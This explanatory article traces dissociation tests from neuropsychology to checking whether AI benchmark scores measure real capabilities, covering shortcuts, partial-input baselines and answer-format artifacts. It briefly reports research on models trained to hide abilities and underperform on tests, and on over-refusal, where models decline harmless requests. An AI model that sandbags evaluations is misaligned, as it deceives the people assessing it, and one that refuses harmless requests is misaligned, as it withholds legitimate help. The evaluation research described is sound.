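# Single and double dissociation tests for AI evaluation metrics

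## Dissociation in neuropsychology and the terms of AI evaluation

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a dissociation test checks whether a system can score well without having the ability the score is meant to measure, or have the ability and still score badly. The idea comes from neuropsychology, which studies how brain damage changes what people can do. When a patient loses one ability but keeps another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation. Since the 1950s, they have used such patterns to argue that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain or mind.

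### Teuber's problem

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term *double dissociation* in 1955. He started from the finding that lesions (areas of damaged tissue) in both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impair visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions about this finding. The first is whether visual discrimination depends only on the temporal lobes, which researchers can study by looking at the effects of damage elsewhere in the brain. The second is whether the temporal lobes serve only visual discrimination.

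An obvious way to test for other functions of the temporal lobes is to try a different task, such as telling things apart by touch. If touch turned out to be normal, that alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that the damaged region is involved in vision and has nothing to do with touch.

Teuber thought this too quick, with Karl Lashley's work on rats in mind. Lashley had found that a rat's habit of running a complex maze suffered when a lesion took more than 15 per cent of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, wherever the lesion lay. The habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50 per cent. A rat that has lost 30 per cent will therefore fail in the complex maze and manage the simple one, not because the two habits depend on different pieces of cortex but because a smaller lesion is enough to disrupt the harder task. Similarly, vision and touch might both use the temporal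 lobes, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Teuber called this possibility a "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

To exclude it, he wanted another patient with the opposite deficit. In his definition, roughly as Davies gives it, patient A performs normally on Task I (say, touch) and badly on Task II (vision), while patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, shows the reverse pattern.

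The argument from this pattern to separate brain areas goes in steps:

- A does badly on Task II, so Task II probably depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion.
- B does well on Task II, so that area probably does not reach as far as the site of B's lesion.
- B does badly on Task I, so Task I is not simply the sturdier of the two tasks. Some damage harms it and leaves Task II alone.

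The same reasoning applies if the tasks are swapped. Teuber wrote that a double dissociation is "what is needed for conclusive proof". Later writers have thought this too strong, because the pattern is evidence for separate mechanisms but doesn't guarantee them.

### Association, single dissociation and double dissociation

An *association* is a pattern in which the same patient does badly on two tasks. Both tasks may rely on the same damaged component of the mind. They may also rely on separate components that are close together in the brain, so that an injury to one usually damages the other.

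A *single dissociation* (Davies says "one-way", Teuber said "simple") is a pattern in which a patient does badly on one task and normally on another, and nobody has shown the reverse. Lashley's rats are an example. Its weakness, which worried Teuber, is that the failed task may be the more demanding one.

A *double dissociation* adds the reverse pattern, usually in a different patient. A difference in difficulty between the tasks then explains the results less easily, because the second patient does worse on the task that looked easier for the first. For this reason, neuropsychologists have given double dissociations more weight than the other patterns.

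### HM and KF

The best-known pair of patients in this literature comes from research on memory. Psychologists distinguish *short-term memory*, which holds a few items for several seconds, from *long-term memory*, which keeps learned information for hours or years. The usual test of short-term memory is the digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat right after hearing it.

HM's epilepsy caused more than 50 generalised convulsions a year. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon W. B. Scoville removed tissue in and around the hippocampus, on the inner side of both temporal lobes. The convulsions became rare, but HM could no longer remember most new events. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes him 14 years after the operation. After six months of weekday work at a rehabilitation centre, he could not describe the place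 or what he did there. His IQ was above average, at 118 in 1962 compared with 104 before the operation, but he scored only 64 on a standard memory scale that year. He made no progress in 215 trials on a maze with 28 choice points, which comparable control subjects master in fewer than 25.

HM's digit span was six forwards and five backwards. That is rather low for a man of his intelligence, but it was higher than before the operation, and another patient with a similar amnesia could repeat nine digits. Milner and colleagues concluded that HM could take in new material and hold it briefly, but had difficulty transferring it to long-term storage. He could still learn some things. He learned to draw while watching his hand in a mirror, and an hour after a test with fragmentary pictures he made 48 per cent fewer errors on the same pictures, without remembering that he had seen them. Normal subjects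 made 78 per cent fewer errors on average.

KF showed the reverse. He was 28 and had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) reports that his digit span was two, but that he was reliable only with single digits. When an experimenter read digits to him at one per second, he repeated all 20 single digits, 12 of 20 pairs, 6 of 20 strings of three and 1 of 20 strings of four.

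Somebody who hears badly or has trouble articulating will also repeat badly, so Warrington and Shallice tested KF for both problems. They read him lists of digits at the same speed and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular digit. He caught all 20 and tapped wrongly once in 60 chances, so he was identifying digits fast enough. He did no better overall when he could point at printed numbers instead of speaking, so an articulation problem is unlikely to explain his poor repetition.

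He performed normally on tests of long-term learning. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, and people of his age average 15.72 with a standard deviation of 2.81. He learned a list of ten spoken words in 7 trials. The 20 control subjects took 9 on average, and 4 of them had still not learned the list after 20 trials. Two months later he recalled seven of the ten words without further practice.

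But KF's deficit was narrower than a general impairment of short-term memory. He got 19 of 20 digit pairs right when they were printed and 12 of 20 when he heard them, which is why the paper's title includes "auditory verbal".

### The model that the two patients counted against

In the 1960s the dominant account of memory was hierarchical. New information went into a short-term store, which passed it on to long-term memory. The psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin set out the best-known version. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) discusses it under its later name, the modal model.

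HM fits this account well, because long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which HM had lost. KF does not fit, because he learned word lists as fast as anybody although his short-term store held only one or two digits. If new material had to pass through that store, he should have learned very little. Tim Shallice later recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, when she first described the case to him, that it was "theoretically impossible". Opinion moved towards models in which material can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for heard words.

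KF is the main evidence against the hierarchical model, but HM also matters, for the reason Teuber gave. KF's case alone could be explained by a single memory system in which repeating digits is more fragile than learning word pairs, so that moderate damage impairs only the digit task. That explanation is hard to maintain given HM, who could repeat digits but could not learn. HM's case alone could be explained by claiming that learning is the more fragile task, but KF is evidence against that.

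Patients like KF posed another problem for the modal model. It made the short-term store responsible for much of thinking as well as remembering, so people with a badly damaged store should have struggled with everyday life. Baddeley reports that they did not. Such patients were rare, and he and Graham Hitch had none to study, so they simulated the damage by having students repeat strings of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. Eight digits should have filled the store and stopped the students from reasoning. Instead, response times rose by about 50 per cent, and the error rate stayed at about 5 per cent. Baddeley and Hitch replaced the single store with several components, which they called "working memory".

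How normal a spared ability appears depends on the test. Baddeley describes a later patient, PV, whose impairment resembled KF's. She learned pairs of words in her native Italian at the normal rate, but when she was given eight Russian words to learn, she had not learned any by the time every control subject knew all eight. KF's word lists used familiar words, and a test with foreign words might have led to a different description of him.

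### Dropping the lesion sites

Teuber's definition requires that the two patients have lesions in different places, because the conclusion drawn from a double dissociation is about regions of the brain. Milner and colleagues, including Teuber, report a double dissociation of this kind. They compared HM and two other amnesic patients with KM, who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. In a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning, KM kept sorting by the old rule, an error that the amnesic patients seldom made. In a face-recognition task, KM made only one mistake when picking out 12 photographed faces from an array of 25, a minute and a half after seeing them, whereas the amnesic patients did badly.

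Cognitive neuropsychology, which developed from the 1960s onwards, studies the components of the mind without assuming where they are in the brain. Its usual definition of a double dissociation is Teuber's without the clause on lesion sites: patient A does well on Task I and badly on Task II, and patient B does the reverse. HM and KF had damage in different places, but the argument about models of memory does not rely on this.

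Researchers still use double dissociations to argue about short-term memory. In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) compared nine patients who had poor memory spans with one patient, HS, who had trouble processing words. HS named 10 of 20 pictures, while the other nine each named at least 18. She correctly repeated 39 of 60 digit strings, while the others averaged 24. Bormann and colleagues call the evidence "unequivocal", which seems generous because healthy controls averaged 55, so HS's span was also below normal. Her span was only less impaired than the others', which is a weaker finding than the textbook definition of a double dissociation requires.

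### The terms of AI evaluation

In AI evaluation, a score and the ability it is meant to measure may dissociate, so that one changes while the other does not. For example, a reading test for a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce text, might have 500 short passages, each with a question and four possible answers.

A *metric* is any rule that turns a system's behaviour or internal state into a score. In the reading test, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly is a metric. Digit span is also a metric, applied to a person instead of a model.

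A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a method for scoring the answers, which lets people compare systems on the same material. The 500 passages, with their questions and answer key, are a benchmark, and accuracy is one of many metrics people could compute from it.

The *target capability* is what people want the metric to measure, in this case understanding a passage well enough to answer questions about it. Nobody observes this capability directly, which is why people use a metric.

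A *shortcut* is a feature of the test set that lets a system predict the right answer without the target capability. Suppose the correct answers in the reading test are longer than the wrong ones. A system that always picks the longest answer will then score well without reading the passages.

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what the model can no longer do. A researcher might set the output of one group of units to zero and rerun the reading test. Ablation corresponds to a lesion, except that the researcher chooses where the damage is and can undo it.

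*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the interpretation people give it. A score of 90 per cent on the reading test shows that the model picks the right answer on most of the 500 items. Whether it also supports the claim that the model understands what it reads depends partly on how well the longest-answer rule would score. Low scores need the same care, since a metric can produce a *false fail* (the capability is present but the score is low) as well as a *false pass* (the score is good but the capability is missing). KF's digit span of two would have been poor evidence about his memory if he had been hard of hearing, so Warrington and Shallice checked that he could pick out spoken digits before they drew any conclusion from it.

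## What a dissociation test of a metric claims and how one is run

Neuropsychologists use patients like HM and KF to draw conclusions about the mechanisms behind two tasks. A dissociation test of a metric uses AI systems to test whether a high score shows that a system has the capability being measured, or whether a low score shows that it doesn't.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the vocabulary of dissociation directly, writing that performance and competence doubly dissociate. By competence they mean a system's capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, and by performance how close its behaviour comes to that standard. For example, a student who cheats can do well in an exam without knowing the subject, and a student who panics can do badly despite knowing it. They complain that people who study language models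 almost always look for the first kind of case and seldom for the second.

Few AI papers use the word "dissociation", though *LexFlip* (2026) lists it among four requirements for a metric of legal meaning. Most researchers who run such a test call it a baseline, a sanity check or a contrast set.

### The four possible cases

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Correct pass | False pass |
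| Low score | False fail | Correct fail |

A false pass refutes the claim that every system with a high score has the capability. In the reading test described earlier, the program that always picks the longest answer is a false pass if it scores well. A false fail refutes the claim that every system with a low score lacks the capability. One example is a model that understands the passages but gets a low score because it writes out its answers in full and the scoring program accepts only a letter from A to D.

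If a metric has both kinds of error, a high score is neither sufficient nor necessary for the capability. It may still be evidence of the capability, because high scorers may have it more often than low scorers do. A few counterexamples do not refute that weaker claim.

A single dissociation is enough to refute the inference from passing a test to having the ability it is meant to measure. Teuber also needed the reverse pattern, to rule out a difference in difficulty between the tasks, but such a difference doesn't make the inference from a metric valid. If the reading test is too easy, systems that can't read pass it, so a pass doesn't show that a system can read.

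The reverse pattern, false fails, matters more when designers want to repair the metric. If the metric produces only false passes, harder items or a higher pass mark may remove them. If it also produces false fails, raising the pass mark will tend to fail more of the capable systems and lowering it will tend to pass more of the incapable ones, so they have to change the items or the scoring.

### The independent ground

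Warrington and Shallice could score KF on both kinds of memory, but nobody can score a capability directly. To call a high-scoring system a false pass, a researcher needs an *independent ground*, which is a reason other than the metric to believe that the capability is absent. Without one, the argument is circular, because if the reading score is the only evidence about a model's reading, nothing could show that the score is wrong.

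*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes how a field can fall into this circular reasoning. People treat good performance on a benchmark as enough to establish a capability, and over time they come to understand the capability in terms of the benchmark, so they can no longer see when it is missing. If "reading comprehension" just means accuracy on these 500 items, false passes are impossible by definition.

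Researchers have several ways to get an independent ground, and a critic can dispute each of them:

- They can build a system so simple that everybody can see what it does. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a giant table of memorised sums, which contains no answer to a sum outside the table. With more complicated systems, a critic can reply that an unfamiliar method is not a missing capability. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite assumption "mechanistic chauvinism".
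- They can remove part of the input, for instance by giving a model the questions and answers of a reading test without the passages. The dispute is then about whether the remainder really is too little, because general knowledge may legitimately answer some of the questions. A poor score doesn't clear the metric either: *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes artificial clues that work only when a system sees both parts of an item.
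- They can plant an ability, by training a model until they know it has the ability, and check whether the metric registers it. They can also train a model to hide what it can do. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, mention work in which researchers programmed models to underperform on tests. A critic can object that such training destroyed the ability instead of hiding it.
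- They can ablate a component that the capability seems to need. The damage may spread to other abilities, or the model may have a second component that does the same job. For broad capabilities nobody knows what to remove in the first place. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that research on the insides of models has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as those to do with Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.
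- They can replace a network's learned weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. This destroys what the network learned but leaves its architecture in place, and the architecture alone may do part of the work.
- They can ask experts to judge the items or the answers. Experts also disagree. When Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 46 papers on benchmarks reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

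Researchers can also test the same ability in a different way. For example, they can ask a language model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences without asking it anything. Millière and Rathkopf report that the probabilities often give the better result. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to questions as its performance.

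But the probability comparison is itself a metric, so when its result differs from the result of asking the model about grammar, choosing between them requires independent grounds. Millière and Rathkopf argue that commenting on grammar is a different skill from keeping track of it, and that the researchers wanted to measure the second. That argument, together with the better result, provides the grounds for preferring the probability comparison, though a higher score alone wouldn't be enough.

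The ground for calling a fail false is often a better explanation of the failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that one failed task rarely rules out a capability that other evidence supports, provided some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the capability's absence does. This standard is reasonable but easy to abuse, since a determined defender can find some excuse for any failure. An explanation is more convincing if it leads to a prediction, such as that the model will succeed once the researcher changes the answer format.

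### What a false pass leaves open

The longest-answer program shows that a system can pass the reading test without reading the passages. It does not show that any particular language model passed that way, since a model may have read every passage even though it didn't need to.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this difference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Paid workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large NLI dataset, and their choice of words often reveals the label.

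Srikanth and Rudinger trained the language model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 70 per cent of the SNLI test items correctly. When trained on both premises and hypotheses, it reached 91 per cent. The hypothesis-only result casts doubt on the higher score, because the second model could have got most of its correct answers without using the premises.

To test this, they picked items that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words without their full order. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. For example, one hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox in a green field, which makes the hypothesis false. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which makes it true. A model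 that ignores the premise would keep giving the old label.

The model trained on both sentences did much better, correctly labelling about 73 per cent of the 300 edited SNLI items on average over the six kinds of label change. Its accuracy was highest, at 90 per cent, when a contradiction became an entailment. When a neutral item became an entailment, accuracy was only 42 per cent, although the paper describes it as consistently above 70. So the model did use the premises, but not equally well for every kind of change. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" and say that using the whole input is necessary but not sufficient for real inference.

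Researchers therefore need only one case, however artificial, to support a claim about the metric, but they need to experiment on a given model to support a claim about how it got its score.

### How much a pass or a fail is worth

Most people who use a metric want to know how much a result should change their mind, and they don't need the metric to be infallible. The size of that change depends on how often systems with the capability pass and how often systems without it pass.

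If 100 of 200 systems have the capability, each system has an even chance of having it before the test. If 90 per cent of the capable systems and 60 per cent of the incapable ones pass, there are 150 passes, 90 of them by capable systems, so a system that passes has the capability with probability 90/150, or 0.6. There are 50 fails, 10 of them by capable systems, so a system that fails has the capability with probability 10/50, or 0.2.

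Now suppose that better items cut the pass rate of the incapable systems from 60 to 10 per cent. Capable systems then account for 90 of the 100 passes, so a system that passes has a 0.9 probability of being capable.

| Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Probability of the capability after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

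The general rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of capable systems ÷ pass rate of incapable systems)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. For a pass, it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 with the original test and 0.9/0.1 = 9 with the improved one. For a fail, it uses the fail rates and is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 with the original test and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 with the improved one.

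Both versions of the test have false passes, so a pass on either doesn't guarantee that a system has the capability. A pass on the improved version is still good evidence that it does. A pass on the original is poor evidence, but a fail is fairly good evidence against the capability, since it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2. The resulting probability also depends on how common the capability is. If only one system in ten has it, a pass raises the probability from 0.1 to about 0.14 on the original test and to 0.5 on the improved one.

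The hard part in practice is estimating the 60 per cent, which has to be the pass rate among the incapable systems that somebody might actually test. The longest-answer program shows only that the rate is above zero for some conceivable group of systems. Its good score is little evidence about real models if none of them relies on answer length, but the problem is serious if training tends to teach models this rule. To estimate the rate, researchers need results from many systems and independent evidence of whether each one has the capability, and they rarely have both.

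### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have an older way of checking what a test measures. A test has *convergent validity* if its results correlate strongly with results from other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less strongly with results from tests of different things. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. They used several methods since two questionnaires may agree simply because both are questionnaires.

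Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what they are meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The method normally compares a new test with one that researchers have already validated. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, which is the independent-ground problem again, so they compared each benchmark with a whole group instead.

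Correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as strong as correlations within each group. In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted similar rankings better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject did (0.138).

The bias benchmark BBQ contains items like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (the difference was 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23). The correlation alone doesn't demonstrate a dissociation, but it suggests looking for two kinds of model: an unprejudiced one that reasons badly, which would falsely fail, and a prejudiced one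 that reasons well enough to spot the missing information, which might falsely pass.

Correlations also make it hard to distinguish abilities that improve together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract underlying capabilities from benchmark scores, the result is often little more than a proxy for model size. Because bigger models do better at most things, two quite different abilities can look like one, and a metric that measures the wrong one can appear valid. In a dissociation test, researchers avoid this problem by finding or making a system that is strong in one ability and weak in the other, much as brain injuries have impaired one kind of memory while sparing another that normally works with it.

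For refusal benchmarks, the contrast comes from differences between the models themselves. These benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, so a model that declined everything would get full marks. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that also decline harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tend to have lower over-refusal scores, where a higher score means the model declines fewer harmless requests. A refusal score used as a measure of good judgement about requests is therefore likely to produce false passes among the most cautious models.

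A researcher can also damage one part of a system at a time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does this to systems that retrieve documents and then generate an answer from them. It tests RAGAS faithfulness, a score meant to measure whether the answer sticks to the retrieved text. On 500 questions, replacing the top document with a worse one lowered the score by 19.3 percentage points. Swapping the language model GPT-4o for the weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered it by 15.9 points. The paper takes this as a failure of discriminant validity, since a user who sees a low score can't tell which part is at fault.

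That reading is fair if people use the score to locate faults. It is less clear that the score mismeasured faithfulness. A model given a useless document may fall back on what it learned in training, which would make its answer less faithful to the document. The researchers would need to check the answers independently before calling the drop an error.

### Where the test fits in validity frameworks

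Several recent frameworks start from a remark that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made about psychological tests in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes it and bases its advice on the claim somebody wants to make. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it takes fairly little further evidence to conclude that it can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, and much more to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A false pass can undermine the conclusion about expert reasoning without undermining the one about textbook problems.

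Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put this as a formula:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

*M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for additional assumptions and *I* for the inference. The scores imply the inference only together with the assumptions. In the reading test, one assumption is that a system can't reach a high score without using the passages. The longest-answer program shows this assumption is false. The scores are still correct, but they no longer support the inference.

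What counts as an independent ground depends partly on what a capability is. Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity. On the causal account, a capability is something real inside the system that causes its scores, so ablation seems the natural evidence. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether evidence and assumptions support a given interpretation of the score. On the nomological account, which he prefers for language models, a capability is defined by its relations to other capabilities and tasks. A pattern of failures on related tasks would then be stronger evidence that a model lacks reasoning than a single odd result.

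A metric that fails a dissociation test may still be useful for comparing models. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. When researchers built a new test set for it, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Koyejo recommends checking separately whether the models' order, the level of their scores and the interpretation of those scores hold up. If a shortcut helps every model equally, their ranking may be sound even though no score means what people think it means. The ranking also becomes less reliable when the shortcut helps some models more than others.

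### Running the test

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps for validating any inference from a benchmark: define it, state the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference accordingly. A dissociation test fits into this scheme as a way of gathering evidence. For the reading test, it might go like this:

1. Write down the inference, including the pass mark. For example: "A model that scores at least 80 per cent can understand a short passage well enough to answer questions about it."
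2. Decide what would refute it. Here that is a false pass. An inference from low scores needs a false fail.
3. Choose or build the test case, and record the independent ground before seeing any score. Otherwise it's tempting to decide afterwards that an inconvenient system had the capability all along.
4. Check the ground without using the metric. If the system is supposed to ignore the passages, swap them around and confirm that its answers stay the same.
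5. Score the system under the same conditions as every other system. Include a random guesser, which gets about 25 per cent with four options, and a system that has the capability on independent grounds.
6. Keep the result for every item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a total alone can't tell anyone whether a gain comes from real ability or from flaws in the items.
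7. Work out how large the gap could be by chance. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 per cent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
8. To make a claim about a particular model, experiment on that model. One could shorten the correct answers so that they are no longer the longest, and see how far its score drops.
9. If enough systems with known grounds are available, estimate the pass rates of capable and incapable ones and calculate the likelihood ratio.
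10. Rewrite the inference so that it claims no more than the evidence supports. If the longest-answer program reaches 80 per cent, the original sentence has to go. "The model picks the right answer on most items built like these" can stay.

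## Benchmarks that can be passed by shortcuts

The easiest way to show that a test has false passes is to find a very simple system that passes it. A system that gives the same answer to every question, for example, scores well on some benchmarks.

### One answer for every question

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by rounding most of its weights to one of three values. They then tested how much ability the compressed version, Cloe, had kept. Cloe scored 62.7 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It scored 69.7 per cent on MRPC, where a system decides whether two sentences mean the same, and 65.7 per cent on CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Within each benchmark, Cloe gave every item the same label, so its accuracy was just the share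 of items for which that label was correct.

The original model had the same three scores, so anyone who divided Cloe's accuracy by the original's would have concluded that Cloe had kept 100 per cent of the ability.

*Balanced accuracy* guards against this mistake. It is the average of the accuracies within each class, so for yes-or-no questions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on items whose answer is yes + accuracy on items whose answer is no)

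Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on the yes items and its accuracy on the no items, so a system that always says yes scores 50 per cent however many yes items the test has. Malik and colleagues credit a model with a capability only if its accuracy exceeds both chance and the share of the most common label by two standard errors, and its balanced accuracy exceeds chance by the same margin. Cloe met both conditions on ten benchmarks.

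The problem also affects larger models. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that accepts images, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Every answer it gave was yes. On 1,852 questions about whether the X-ray shows a particular finding, its accuracy was 59.7 per cent and its balanced accuracy 50.0 per cent. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so always answering yes scores 100 per cent. Balanced accuracy can't correct for this because the block has no questions whose answer is no.

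These checks detect only systems that always give the same answer. A system that answers no whenever a certain word appears in the question may have good balanced accuracy and still lack the capability.

### The partial-input test

To find shortcuts of that sort, researchers use a *partial-input baseline*, which works as follows:

1. Choose a part that the task supposedly can't be solved without, such as the X-rays in a radiology test.
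2. Delete it from every item. Leave the remaining text and the scoring rule alone.
3. Score a system on what is left. It can be an existing model or one trained on the incomplete items. Training usually finds more, since the model can learn patterns peculiar to the benchmark.
4. Compare the score with chance, or with the share of the commonest label if that is higher.
5. Compare it with the score on complete items.

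Suppose a model gets 45 per cent on a four-option reading test without the passages and 85 per cent with them. Its score without the passages is 20 points above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so the questions and options must contain clues to the answers. The passages also help the model, since adding them raises its score by 40 points.

The change in a model's total score can understate how many answers depend on the images. If removing the images turns 10 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 8 per cent from wrong to right, the score falls by only 2 percentage points, although the images affected 18 per cent of the answers. *JMed48k* (2026) therefore counts four outcomes for 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese medical licensing exams: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. Some designers now include tests with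 missing inputs when they introduce a benchmark. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark for models that process images, tests them without the image in one setting and without the question in another.

### Inference from one sentence

The test became well known through natural language inference. To build the SNLI dataset, paid workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that was true, one that was false and one that might be true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it reached 53.9 and 52.3 per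 cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

The workers had different habits for each type of hypothesis. For false hypotheses, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. They also wrote about cats, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. True hypotheses tended to have general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Open hypotheses were longer and often added a purpose. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the example in their instructions, which had "animals outdoors" in the true hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in the open one.

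Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. On SPR, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, it scored 86.6 per cent, higher than the best published result for systems given both sentences (80.6 per cent). On the other four datasets it did no better than guessing the most common label, though on one of them, ADD-1, it still scored 85.3 per cent.

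A hypothesis-only model can't detect shortcuts that involve comparing the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for these in a different way. They worked out three rules that a model might be following and built a test set, HANS, with many items on which the rules give the wrong answer:

- *Lexical overlap*: if all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, call it true. The rule fails for "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".
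- *Subsequence*: if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, call it true. It fails for "The nurse beside the pilot laughed" and "The pilot laughed".
- *Constituent*: if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, call it true. It fails for "If the train was late, Anna walked" and "The train was late".

Models trained on MultiNLI did very badly on HANS, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the rules. Few examples in the training data contradicted them. Gururangan and colleagues had found that 8.8 per cent of the true hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others, and that MultiNLI showed a similar trend.

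Also in 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test of argument comprehension in which a system chooses which of two statements links a reason to a claim. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues report in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) that BERT could answer correctly by looking for cues such as "not" and "will not". When Niven and Kao altered the items so that these cues worked against the models, accuracy was poor.

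*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of items that people wrote to fool models. In its second round, RoBERTa scored 43.3 per cent with both sentences and 42.6 per cent with the hypothesis alone. Both scores are low, and RoBERTa trained on the same data scored about 86 per cent on MultiNLI, so the gap is probably narrow because the new items were too hard for the model, not because the hypothesis was enough to answer them.

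### Multiple-choice tests without the questions

Large language models can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, even when they haven't been trained to do so. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, where most questions have four options.

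One question asked which of four things best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among answer options without seeing the question. They used the benchmark's own training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test items and scored it on the other half.

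| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

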